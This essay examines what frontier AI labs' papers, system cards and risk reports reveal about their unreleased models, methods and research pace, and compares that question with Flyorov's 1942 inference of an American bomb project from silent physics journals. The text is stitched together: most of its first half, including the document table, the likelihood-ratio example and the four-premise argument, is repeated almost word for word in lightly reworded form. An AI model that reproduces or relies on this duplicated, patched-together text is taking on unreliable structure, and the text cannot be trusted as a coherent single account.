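# What frontier AI labs' publications reveal about their internal progress

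## What outsiders try to learn from a lab's publications

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Academics, regulators, competitors and forecasters outside these companies rarely see their research directly, so they read what the labs publish and try to infer the rest. For most of the 2010s they relied on research papers, because industrial AI groups published much as university departments did. The labs have since become more guarded about how they build their models, but they have also started to publish other documents, some well over a hundred pages long, on what their models can do and how dangerous they might be. It is not obvious how much of this material helps an outsider judge how far along a lab is.

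### Who writes the documents, and who checks them

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | The researchers who did the work, sometimes with university co-authors | Months after the work, once a journal or conference accepts it | Reviewers outside the lab, who judge the text and seldom rerun the experiments |
| Preprint | The same researchers | Whenever they and their employer choose to post it | Nobody outside, until readers respond |
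| Technical report (how the lab built a model and how the model performs) | The team behind the model | With the model's release or soon after | Usually only the lab |
| System card, or model card (capabilities, safety tests, safeguards) | The lab's safety and evaluation staff | Usually on release day | The lab; outside testers sometimes contribute results |
| Risk report (dangers of the lab's models, sometimes including unreleased ones) | Safety staff, with executives' approval | On a schedule | The lab, and sometimes an outside reviewer |
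| Blog post | Researchers or communications staff | Any time | Only the lab |

The categories overlap. A single result can appear as a blog post, then as a preprint a month later and a conference paper the following year. Peer review is the most independent check in the table, but reviewers see only what the lab submits, not the results it withholds.

The risk report is the newest kind of publication. Anthropic (2026) says its own began with a rewrite of its safety policy in February 2026. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft the report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. A new report comes out every three to six months and describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. It must cover every publicly released model, as well as any internal model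 that Anthropic judges could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either through automated research or through misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend). Internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research are included automatically, but otherwise Anthropic's own judgement determines which internal models readers learn about.

The policy requires outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and is also so heavily redacted that a public reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also ask for a review. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed the section on automated research in the first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February,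 although the policy did not require it.

### Three separate unknowns

"Internal progress" can mean how capable a lab's unreleased models are, which methods it has found, or how fast its research is moving. These don't always go together. A lab might have a very strong model that it built with well-known methods and a lot of computing power, or a clever method that it has not yet tried at scale. So a document can be informative about one kind of progress and nearly useless for judging the others.

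Outsiders try to learn how capable a lab's models are, including those it hasn't released. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2 that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and does not intend to release. Outsiders learned that a stronger model existed, but they had no right to learn how Anthropic made it, because the company's policy allows it to redact training methods as intellectual property.

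"Attention Is All You Need," a 2017 paper from Google, is the classic example of a publication that reveals a method. It introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and described it in enough detail for others to rebuild it. But outsiders could not work out from the paper what Google's best internal system could do that summer, or how soon the next advance would come.

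Pace is the hardest of the three to determine. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that its staff averaged a fourfold productivity gain from a model called Mythos Preview. That figure is relevant to pace but doesn't measure it, and it identifies no method. Anthropic's policy distinguishes researchers' productivity from the rate of progress because doubling an input need not double the output. In the policy's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. A fourfold gain in staff productivity could accompany an increase in the rate of progress far smaller than that doubling.

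Benchmark scores are also inconclusive evidence of a lab's internal progress. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that a good score may not lead to higher productivity in a real workplace, and that the benchmarks mostly test software engineering and omit work such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They think outsiders could use public sources to estimate two better indicators, the number of researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power.

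### Models that stay inside

Two of the three unknowns depend on internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues deliberately use a broader definition, which includes any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. The narrower definition suits a question about hidden capability, but the broader one is better for studying the pace of research, since a model on public sale can also speed up its maker's work.

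Labs' internal progress matters because AI systems may come to speed up AI research, and the speed-up would begin inside the labs. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first within the companies that build them, and some may never be used outside them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise gives a company an advantage too valuable to pass up. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. The study's own breakdown is more even. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected labs to keep research-capable models in house, a fifth expected public release, and the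 rest thought it would depend. The sample is small, and the recruitment favoured people already interested in the subject. Some interviewees also argued reasonably that such systems would not stay hidden, because labs need revenue, insiders leak and companies like to boast. But if the majority is right, a lab could go from ordinary progress to very fast progress between one paper and the next, and outsiders who rely on papers would find out late, perhaps after the lab had replaced the models that did the work.

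### How far a document should move a reader

The usual tool for weighing evidence of this sort is the likelihood ratio. Take the probability of an observation if some hypothesis is true and divide it by the probability of the same observation if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation was equally likely either way, so it carries no information. The further the ratio lies from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, turns the ratio into a change of belief:

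posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds a person gave the hypothesis before the observation, and posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab's research has sped up sharply this year, which is odds of 1 to 4. The lab then publishes twice as many papers as last year. If the lab publishes nearly everything it does, this doubling might have a 60% probability if research has sped up sharply and 15% if it hasn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, so the odds become 1 to 1 and the forecaster should move to 50%. Now suppose that managers choose what to publish, and that they publish more or less for their own reasons, such as recruiting. The doubling might then have a 30% probability with a speed-up and 25% without one. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the forecaster should move only to about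 23%.

Different publication processes can produce the same set of papers, so a reader who knows little about a lab's process can't say with any confidence how strongly its papers favor one explanation over another. The same reasoning applies to missing papers, as when a Soviet physicist in 1942 took the disappearance of American articles on nuclear fission as a sign of a secret bomb project.

### The case that papers are now weaker evidence

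The argument runs as follows.

1. Labs publish a smaller, or a more selected, part of their work than they used to.
2. Their publications contain less about how they make their models.
3. The publications appear late relative to the pace of the work.
4. The newer documents, chiefly system cards and risk reports, do not make up the loss.

So papers are weaker evidence of internal progress than they were.

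The conclusion about papers depends only on the first three premises. The fourth addresses the obvious objection that an outsider can read something else. All four premises are empirical claims that could be false.

A count of publications could in principle refute premise 1, but it would have to show both that labs still publish the same share of their results and that they publish commercially valuable or embarrassing results as often as harmless ones. Premise 1 holds if either is false, and a lab that publishes as many papers as ever may still hold back the few that matter. The share is hard to calculate because only the lab knows how many results it never wrote up.

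Premise 2 starts with better support. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* found that developers released 81 of 102 notable models of 2025 without the training code and made the code open source for 4. For several of the most resource-intensive models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size of the dataset or the length of the training run. The premise would fail if an outside team could still rebuild a recent model, at least roughly, from the lab's own account of it. It would also matter much less if outsiders could recover the missing facts some other way. They partly can for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The research group Epoch AI, whose data Stanford HAI uses, estimates compute from the hardware and its use, or by counting operations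 from the model's design and data. Where neither is possible, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark performance. That last method can't show whether a lab has found a more efficient way to train, because it assumes the usual relation between compute and performance.

Premise 3 concerns how much a lab gets done while outsiders wait to learn of its work, so the delay matters relative to the time between model generations. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023, according to Field and colleagues. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. These intervals aren't strictly comparable, because one ends in a release and the other in an announcement, but they don't suggest that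 outsiders now wait longer in calendar time. To refute the premise, someone would have to show that the delay has stayed level or shrunk as a fraction of the time between model generations. This would have to hold for methods as well as models, and a lab has much less reason to announce a method, because it can use one without selling it.

Premise 4 is where I would expect the most argument from the labs' defenders, and they have something to point to.

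## What outsiders try to learn from a lab's publications

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Academics, regulators, competitors and forecasters outside such a company rarely see its research directly, so they try to infer the rest from what it publishes. For most of the 2010s they relied mainly on research papers, because industrial AI groups published much as university departments did. The labs have since become more guarded about how they build their models, but they have also started to issue other documents, some well over a hundred pages long, on what their models can do and how dangerous they might be. It is not obvious how much of this material helps outsiders judge how far along a lab really is.

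### Who writes the documents, and who checks them

| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | The researchers who did the work, sometimes with university co-authors | Months after the work, once a journal or conference accepts it | Reviewers outside the lab, who judge the text and seldom rerun the experiments |
| Preprint | The same researchers | Whenever they and their employer choose to post it | Nobody outside, until readers respond |
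| Technical report (how the lab built a model and how the model performs) | The team behind the model | With the model's release or soon after | Usually only the lab |
| System card, or model card (capabilities, safety tests, safeguards) | The lab's safety and evaluation staff | Usually on release day | The lab; outside testers sometimes contribute results |
| Risk report (dangers of the lab's models, sometimes including unreleased ones) | Safety staff, with executives' approval | On a schedule | The lab, and sometimes an outside reviewer |
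| Blog post | Researchers or communications staff | Any time | Only the lab |

The categories overlap. A single result can appear as a blog post, then as a preprint a month later and a conference paper the following year. Peer review is the most independent check in the table, but reviewers see only what the authors submit, not the results the lab kept back.

The risk report is the newest kind of publication. Anthropic (2026) traces its own to a rewrite of its safety policy that February. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts draft the report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it. A new report comes out every three to six months and describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. It must cover every publicly released model and any internal model that the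 company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It must cover other internal models only if Anthropic judges that they could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, either through automated research or through misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend), so the company decides which of these models readers learn about.

The policy requires outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and is so heavily redacted that a public reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can also ask for a review. Some reviews happen without being required. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reviewed the section on automated research in the first of these reports, Anthropic's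 February *Risk Report* (2026).

### Three separate unknowns

"Internal progress" can mean how capable a lab's unreleased models are, which methods it has found, or how fast its research is moving. Progress on one does not imply progress on the others. A lab might have a very strong model built with well-known methods and a great deal of computing power, or a clever method it has not yet tried at scale. A document can therefore be informative about one kind of progress and nearly useless on the others.

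Outsiders try to learn how capable a lab's unreleased models are. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company described it as one of many exploratory versions that it trains and does not intend to release. Outsiders learned that a stronger model existed, but Anthropic did not have to reveal how it had made the model, because its policy allows it to redact training methods as intellectual property.

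The classic example of a paper that taught outsiders a method is "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), in which researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The paper described the design in enough detail for others to rebuild it, but outsiders couldn't tell from it what Google's best internal system could do that summer or how soon the next advance would come.

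Pace is the hardest of the three to determine. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that its staff experienced a mean fourfold productivity gain from a model called Mythos Preview. That figure bears on pace but doesn't measure it, and it identifies no method. Anthropic's policy separates researchers' productivity from the rate of progress because doubling an input need not double the output. In the policy's worked example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, so effective scale would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times. A fourfold gain in staff productivity could accompany a far smaller increase in the rate of progress than a doubling.

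Benchmark scores are also inconclusive. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that a good score may not mean higher productivity in a real workplace, and that the benchmarks mostly test software engineering, leaving out work such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They think outsiders could estimate some better indicators from public sources, namely how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power.

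### Models that stay inside

Two of the three unknowns, capability and pace, depend on internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues deliberately use a broader definition, which includes any model that does privileged work inside a lab, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. The narrower definition suits questions about hidden capability, but the broader one is better for questions about the pace of research, because a model on public sale can also speed up its maker's work.

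Labs' internal progress matters because AI systems may come to speed up AI research, and the speed-up would begin inside the labs. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first within the companies that build them, and some perhaps never to be used outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that automating scarce expertise gives a company a commercial advantage too valuable to pass up. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for themselves. The study's breakdown is less lopsided. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected labs to keep research-capable models in house, a fifth expected public release,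 and the rest thought it would depend. The sample is small, and the recruitment favoured people already interested in the subject. Some interviewees also made a decent case against the majority view, arguing that labs need revenue, insiders leak and companies like to boast. But if the majority is right, a lab could go from ordinary progress to very fast progress between one paper and the next, and outsiders who rely on papers would find out late, perhaps after the lab had already replaced the models that did the work.

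### How far a document should move a reader

The usual tool for weighing evidence of this sort is the likelihood ratio. Take the probability of an observation if some hypothesis is true and divide it by the probability of the same observation if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 means the observation was equally likely either way, so it carries no information. The further the ratio lies from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, turns the ratio into a change of belief:

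posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds a person gave the hypothesis before the observation, and posterior odds are the odds they should give it afterwards.

In this example with invented numbers, a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a lab's research has sped up sharply this year. The lab then publishes twice as many papers as last year. If it publishes nearly all its research, the probability of such a jump might be 60% with a real speed-up and 15% without one. The ratio is 4, so the odds become 1 to 1 and the forecaster should move to 50%. But if managers choose which papers to release, and release more or fewer for reasons of their own, such as recruiting, the probability of the same jump might be 30% with a speed-up and 25% without one. The ratio falls to 1.2, and the forecaster should move only to about 23%.

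The papers are the same in both cases, but the process that produced them differs, and a reader who knows little about that process can't estimate the ratio with any confidence. The rule also applies to papers that don't appear. In 1942, for example, a Soviet physicist took the disappearance of American articles on nuclear fission as a sign of a secret bomb project.

### The case that papers are now weaker evidence

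The argument runs as follows.

1. Labs publish a smaller, or a more selected, part of their work than they used to.
2. Their publications contain less about how they make their models.
3. The publications appear late relative to the pace of the work.
4. The newer documents, chiefly system cards and risk reports, do not make up the loss.

So papers are weaker evidence of internal progress than they were.

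The conclusion about papers depends only on the first three premises. The fourth is included to rule out the objection that an outsider can read something other than papers. All four are empirical claims that could be false.

A count could in principle refute premise 1 by showing that labs still publish the same share of their results, and that they publish commercially valuable or embarrassing results as often as harmless ones. Both are necessary because of the "or" in premise 1. A lab that publishes as many papers as ever may still hold back the few that matter. The share is hard for outsiders to calculate because they can count papers, but only the lab knows how many results it never wrote up.

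Premise 2 starts with better support. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released 81 of 102 notable models of 2025 without the training code and made the code open source for 4. For several of the most resource-intensive models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size of the dataset or the length of the training run. The premise would fail if an outside team could still rebuild a recent model, at least roughly, from the lab's own account of it. It would also matter much less if outsiders could recover the missing facts some other way. They can partly do this for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The research group Epoch AI, whose data Stanford HAI uses, estimates compute from the hardware and its use, or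 by counting operations from the model's design and data. Where neither is possible, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark performance. That last method cannot show whether a lab has found a more efficient way to train, because it assumes the usual relation between compute and performance.

Premise 3 concerns how much a lab gets done while outsiders wait, so the delay has to be measured against the lab's pace of development. Field and colleagues recall that OpenAI reported spending six months on safety work and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The two intervals are not quite comparable, since one ends in a release and the other in an announcement, but they don't suggest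 that outsiders now wait longer in calendar time. To refute the premise, someone would have to show that the delay has stayed level or shrunk as a fraction of the time between model generations, for methods as well as for models. A lab has much less reason to announce a method, because it can use one without ever selling it.

Premise 4 would be false if a reader of system cards, risk reports and outside reviews could now estimate all three unknowns at least as well as a reader of papers once could. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) offers some evidence that this is possible. It says that in the spring of 2026 the nonprofit gained access that conference reviewers don't get, covering the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and nonpublic information on how the companies use them, and it published its conclusions. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes risk reports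 as a gain in transparency but adds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Those self-reports can be thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) observed that Anthropic's models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company judged their research ability mainly from a survey of 16 members of staff. Charnock and colleagues note that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments.

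The premise may also hold for one thing outsiders want to learn but not for another. For example, they can learn more about a lab's capabilities from a risk report that reveals a stronger hidden model than from many papers, but the report doesn't help them learn the lab's methods.

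## The Soviet inference from silent physics journals

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (often spelled Flerov in English) took missing American papers as a sign of a bomb project. This is the classic case of an outsider learning about hidden research from what scientists had stopped publishing. It is easier to check than similar inferences about today's AI labs, because historians have since gone through many of the documents on both sides and can say why the American papers stopped appearing and what else Soviet leaders knew at the time.

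### Szilard's attempt at secrecy, 1939

The idea of keeping fission research out of print came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. Weart (1976) reconstructed the story in *Scientists with a secret* from the participants' letters and later interviews. As early as 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unreceptive because they found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which it was in the form he then had in mind.

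The discovery of fission in December 1938 made the danger more concrete. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and if each split releases more than one new neutron, a growing chain of splits can follow. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that this might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists should perhaps keep such work out of print. But he presented the letter as background to a cable he might send later. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

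Physicists at Columbia had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publishing them.

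For a couple of weeks the plan nearly worked. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris to propose that authors still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what and when, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. A group in Washington that had also seen neutrons coming from uranium agreed to withhold future papers.

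The Paris group refused to join the secrecy pact. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and he and his colleagues strongly doubted that every laboratory would comply. They also needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. Joliot was also misled by a news release from Science Service, an American agency, which wrongly described the French result as confirming what the Washington group had already announced. The neutrons seen in Washington were a side effect of radioactivity in the fission fragments and were too few to sustain a chain reaction. But Joliot thought the secret was out, and he replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late.

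On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart credits it with prompting George Thomson to warn the British government and German physicists to make two separate approaches to their own authorities. He thinks it may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. So published research had alerted at least two governments before the journals went silent.

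### The committee that stopped the papers, 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, continued. In February 1940, Szilard withheld a paper he had written on the prospects for a nuclear reactor, and he kept asking others to withhold theirs.

One result Szilard wanted to suppress was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant carbon could serve as a moderator, the light material that most reactor designs need to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the value, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists later measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed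 too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

In late May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper arguing that uranium-238, the common form of the metal, would turn inside a reactor into a new element that could undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element now called plutonium, without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, now called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in Turner's sequence. McMillan and Abelson hadn't seen the connection with bombs, but other physicists had, and some protested from as far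 away as Britain.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was already setting up a system to screen papers on fission. He chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, and on his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him these papers before printing them. Committee members reviewed them by mail, cleared the harmless ones for publication and showed the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected the withheld papers to appear eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission. Turner's paper was not published until 1946, nor were the Berkeley reports on plutonium itself, which the *Physical Review* had received in early 1941.

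The government had no part in this. When Szilard raised secrecy with the official uranium committee on 27 April 1940, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves, but Szilard got no other help. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) dates the start of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, to the summer of 1940. That is two years too early, because the US Army did not take over the work until the summer of 1942. The papers disappeared because a few physicists feared a German bomb, when the United States had no serious programme to hide.

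### What Flyorov noticed

Flyorov had a personal reason to follow the American journals. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak, both students of Igor Kurchatov in Leningrad, discovered spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, their detector kept registering fissions after they removed the neutron source. Kurchatov insisted on a control experiment, so they repeated the measurement at night in a Moscow metro station, where cosmic rays could not interfere.

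The *Physical Review* published their report in the volume after the one containing McMillan and Abelson's letter, just as Breit's committee was ending open publication on the subject. Ptak, a bookseller who has written about the paper, says it drew no comment because the Americans did not want to reveal what they were doing. That may be so, but one unanswered paper is weak evidence, since many good short reports get no published reply.

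The German invasion of June 1941 broke up the Leningrad group. Flyorov went to train as an air force engineer, and at the end of that year he got leave to visit Kazan, where his institute had moved. He gave a seminar there on the military use of nuclear energy. One listener remembered his argument as serious and well grounded, but Abram Ioffe, the institute's director, was reserved. Flyorov then sent Kurchatov several pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb that would fire one piece of material into another like a shell from a gun, but Kurchatov did not reply. In the spring and summer of 1942 Flyorov wrote to Stalin, to Stalin's secretary, and to Sergei Kaftanov, the official responsible for applying science to the war.

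According to *Атомная эра* ("The Atomic Era"), a history based on the archive of the Russian Academy of Sciences, he had noticed that papers on nuclear subjects had suddenly stopped appearing abroad, and he took this to mean that secret work on nuclear weapons had begun in the West. Sonicbomb, a hobby site, adds that he also pointed to the absence of prominent Western nuclear physicists from the literature on fission. That would have strengthened his case a little, but it is less certain than the report about the missing papers, because other claims on the site about the letter don't hold up when checked.

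Sources disagree on when the disappearance began. *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project"), a history from Flyorov's old institute (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), dates it to the middle of 1940, which fits the timing of Breit's committee. Kovalchuk and colleagues date it to the end of that year. On either date, the silence had lasted well over a year when Flyorov wrote to Stalin about it.

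Flyorov's letter to Stalin proposed a meeting on nuclear research and warned that if the West succeeded first, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of having abandoned the work. According to Dyakov and Gurevich, it is still unclear what happened to his original letters to the government, although the substance of his proposals is well known.

### Other explanations for the silence

Flyorov was right that the Americans were working on a bomb by 1942. Whether the journals gave him good grounds to think so depends on what else could have kept physics papers out of them. There were other possible causes, including general wartime censorship, which was public knowledge. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, to keep data of even indirect military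 value from the enemy. The same article also reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy, and that other journals were getting thinner.

A reader of the magazine could therefore learn directly that Berkeley's nuclear research was secret. But general censorship also makes the absence of any one subject weaker evidence, because papers on many subjects of possible military use would have disappeared whether or not anyone was building a bomb. Physicists had also left their usual research for other war work, especially radar, and would not have been writing about fission.

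An American who noticed early in 1942 that Soviet work on fission had largely stopped appearing, and who reasoned as Flyorov did, would have inferred a Soviet bomb project that did not yet exist. Kurchatov spent the late summer and autumn of 1941 on the Black Sea, protecting warships from magnetic mines, and by 26 October his team had demagnetised more than 50 ships. That year two of his colleagues, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, sent a journal the second part of a review of uranium fission. It contained a correct estimate of the critical mass, the amount of material that a chain reaction needs, but was not published until 1983.

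Like Flyorov, the chemist Vitaly Khlopin saw the silence as a possible sign of secret work. In May 1942 the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, asked the Academy of Sciences whether anyone could make practical use of nuclear energy. Khlopin, who chaired the Academy's uranium commission, answered that Western publications on the subject had almost stopped over the past year. He thought this was the only reason to believe that foreign governments took the work seriously and were doing it in secret. He nevertheless judged it very unlikely that anyone would use nuclear energy for military purposes during the war, and asked the GRU to pass on any information it obtained.

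Two well-informed readers, Flyorov and Khlopin, agreed that the silence pointed to secret research but disagreed about what to do, because they disagreed about whether a bomb was feasible in time. The journals provided little evidence on that question. Flyorov already thought it was feasible, having argued the case in Kazan and sketched a design, so signs of a foreign programme alarmed him. Khlopin had earlier reviewed and rejected a Soviet proposal for a uranium bomb, and the same signs concerned him much less.

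### Whether the letter started the Soviet programme

Popular accounts credit Flyorov's letter to Stalin with starting the Soviet project, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, an anniversary piece from Scientific Russia, says that Flyorov came across some recent foreign magazines, reached the right conclusion and wrote to Stalin, and that the authorities recalled him from the front in 1943 once intelligence had confirmed his suspicions. Sonicbomb goes further and says that the programme officially began in April 1942, when Stalin received the letter.

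| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By October 1941 | Soviet intelligence has the text of a British report on the military use of nuclear energy | Dyakov and Gurevich |
| May 1942 | The GRU questions the Academy, and Khlopin replies | *Атомная эра* |
| Spring and summer 1942 | Flyorov writes to Stalin, Stalin's secretary and Kaftanov | *Атомная эра* |
| 5 June 1942 | A government commission recalls Flyorov and other physicists from the army | Dyakov and Gurevich |
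| August 1942 | The GRU sends Kaftanov intelligence on foreign work | *Атомная эра* |
| 20 August 1942 | Flyorov rejoins the staff of his institute | Dyakov and Gurevich |
| 28 September 1942 | Stalin signs an order to resume uranium research | *Атомная эра* |
| 11 February 1943 | A second order makes Kurchatov scientific leader | Kovalchuk and colleagues |
| 12 April 1943 | The Academy founds Laboratory No. 2 for the project | Kovalchuk and colleagues |

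Several parts of the legend don't fit these dates. The army released Flyorov in 1942, before Stalin's order. The order came about five months after April, and it asked only for a report by 1 April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Dyakov and Gurevich do place the first government decisions in May 1942, but they say these led to organisational steps only at the end of the year and that real work began in the spring of 1943.

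Viktor Maslov and Vladimir Shpinel, of the physics institute in Kharkov, had already filed a secret application for a Soviet bomb in October 1940. Their design would not have worked, though the principle of bringing together a critical mass of uranium was sound. In his *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, Maslov (1941) urged the army to set up a uranium laboratory and based his argument on recent research papers, most of them published abroad. Papers that foreign journals printed before they went quiet had therefore given a Soviet physicist grounds to propose a bomb more than a year before Flyorov wrote to Stalin.

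The British document is the most important one in the table. It was one of two reports by the MAUD Committee, which assessed whether nuclear energy had a military use and recommended how to pursue it. Soviet intelligence had it at least several months before Flyorov's letters to the government. In *Bomb Geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg credit secret reports of this kind with changing the Kremlin's view that a nuclear weapon lay far in the future. The Wilson Center, an American research institute that publishes translated Soviet documents, credits both intelligence and prodding from Stalin's own scientists.

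The best evidence that the letter had some effect comes from Kaftanov, who recalled in 1985 that Flyorov's letter and the GRU's material together led him to approach Ioffe, and that the two then wrote to the State Defence Committee, the wartime cabinet under Stalin. According to *Атомная эра*, their note became the basis of the September order. Kaftanov was unusually well placed to understand Flyorov. The historian David Holloway, whom Dyakov and Gurevich cite, found that Kaftanov had visited the Berlin laboratory of Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, during the brief period of Soviet-German friendship.

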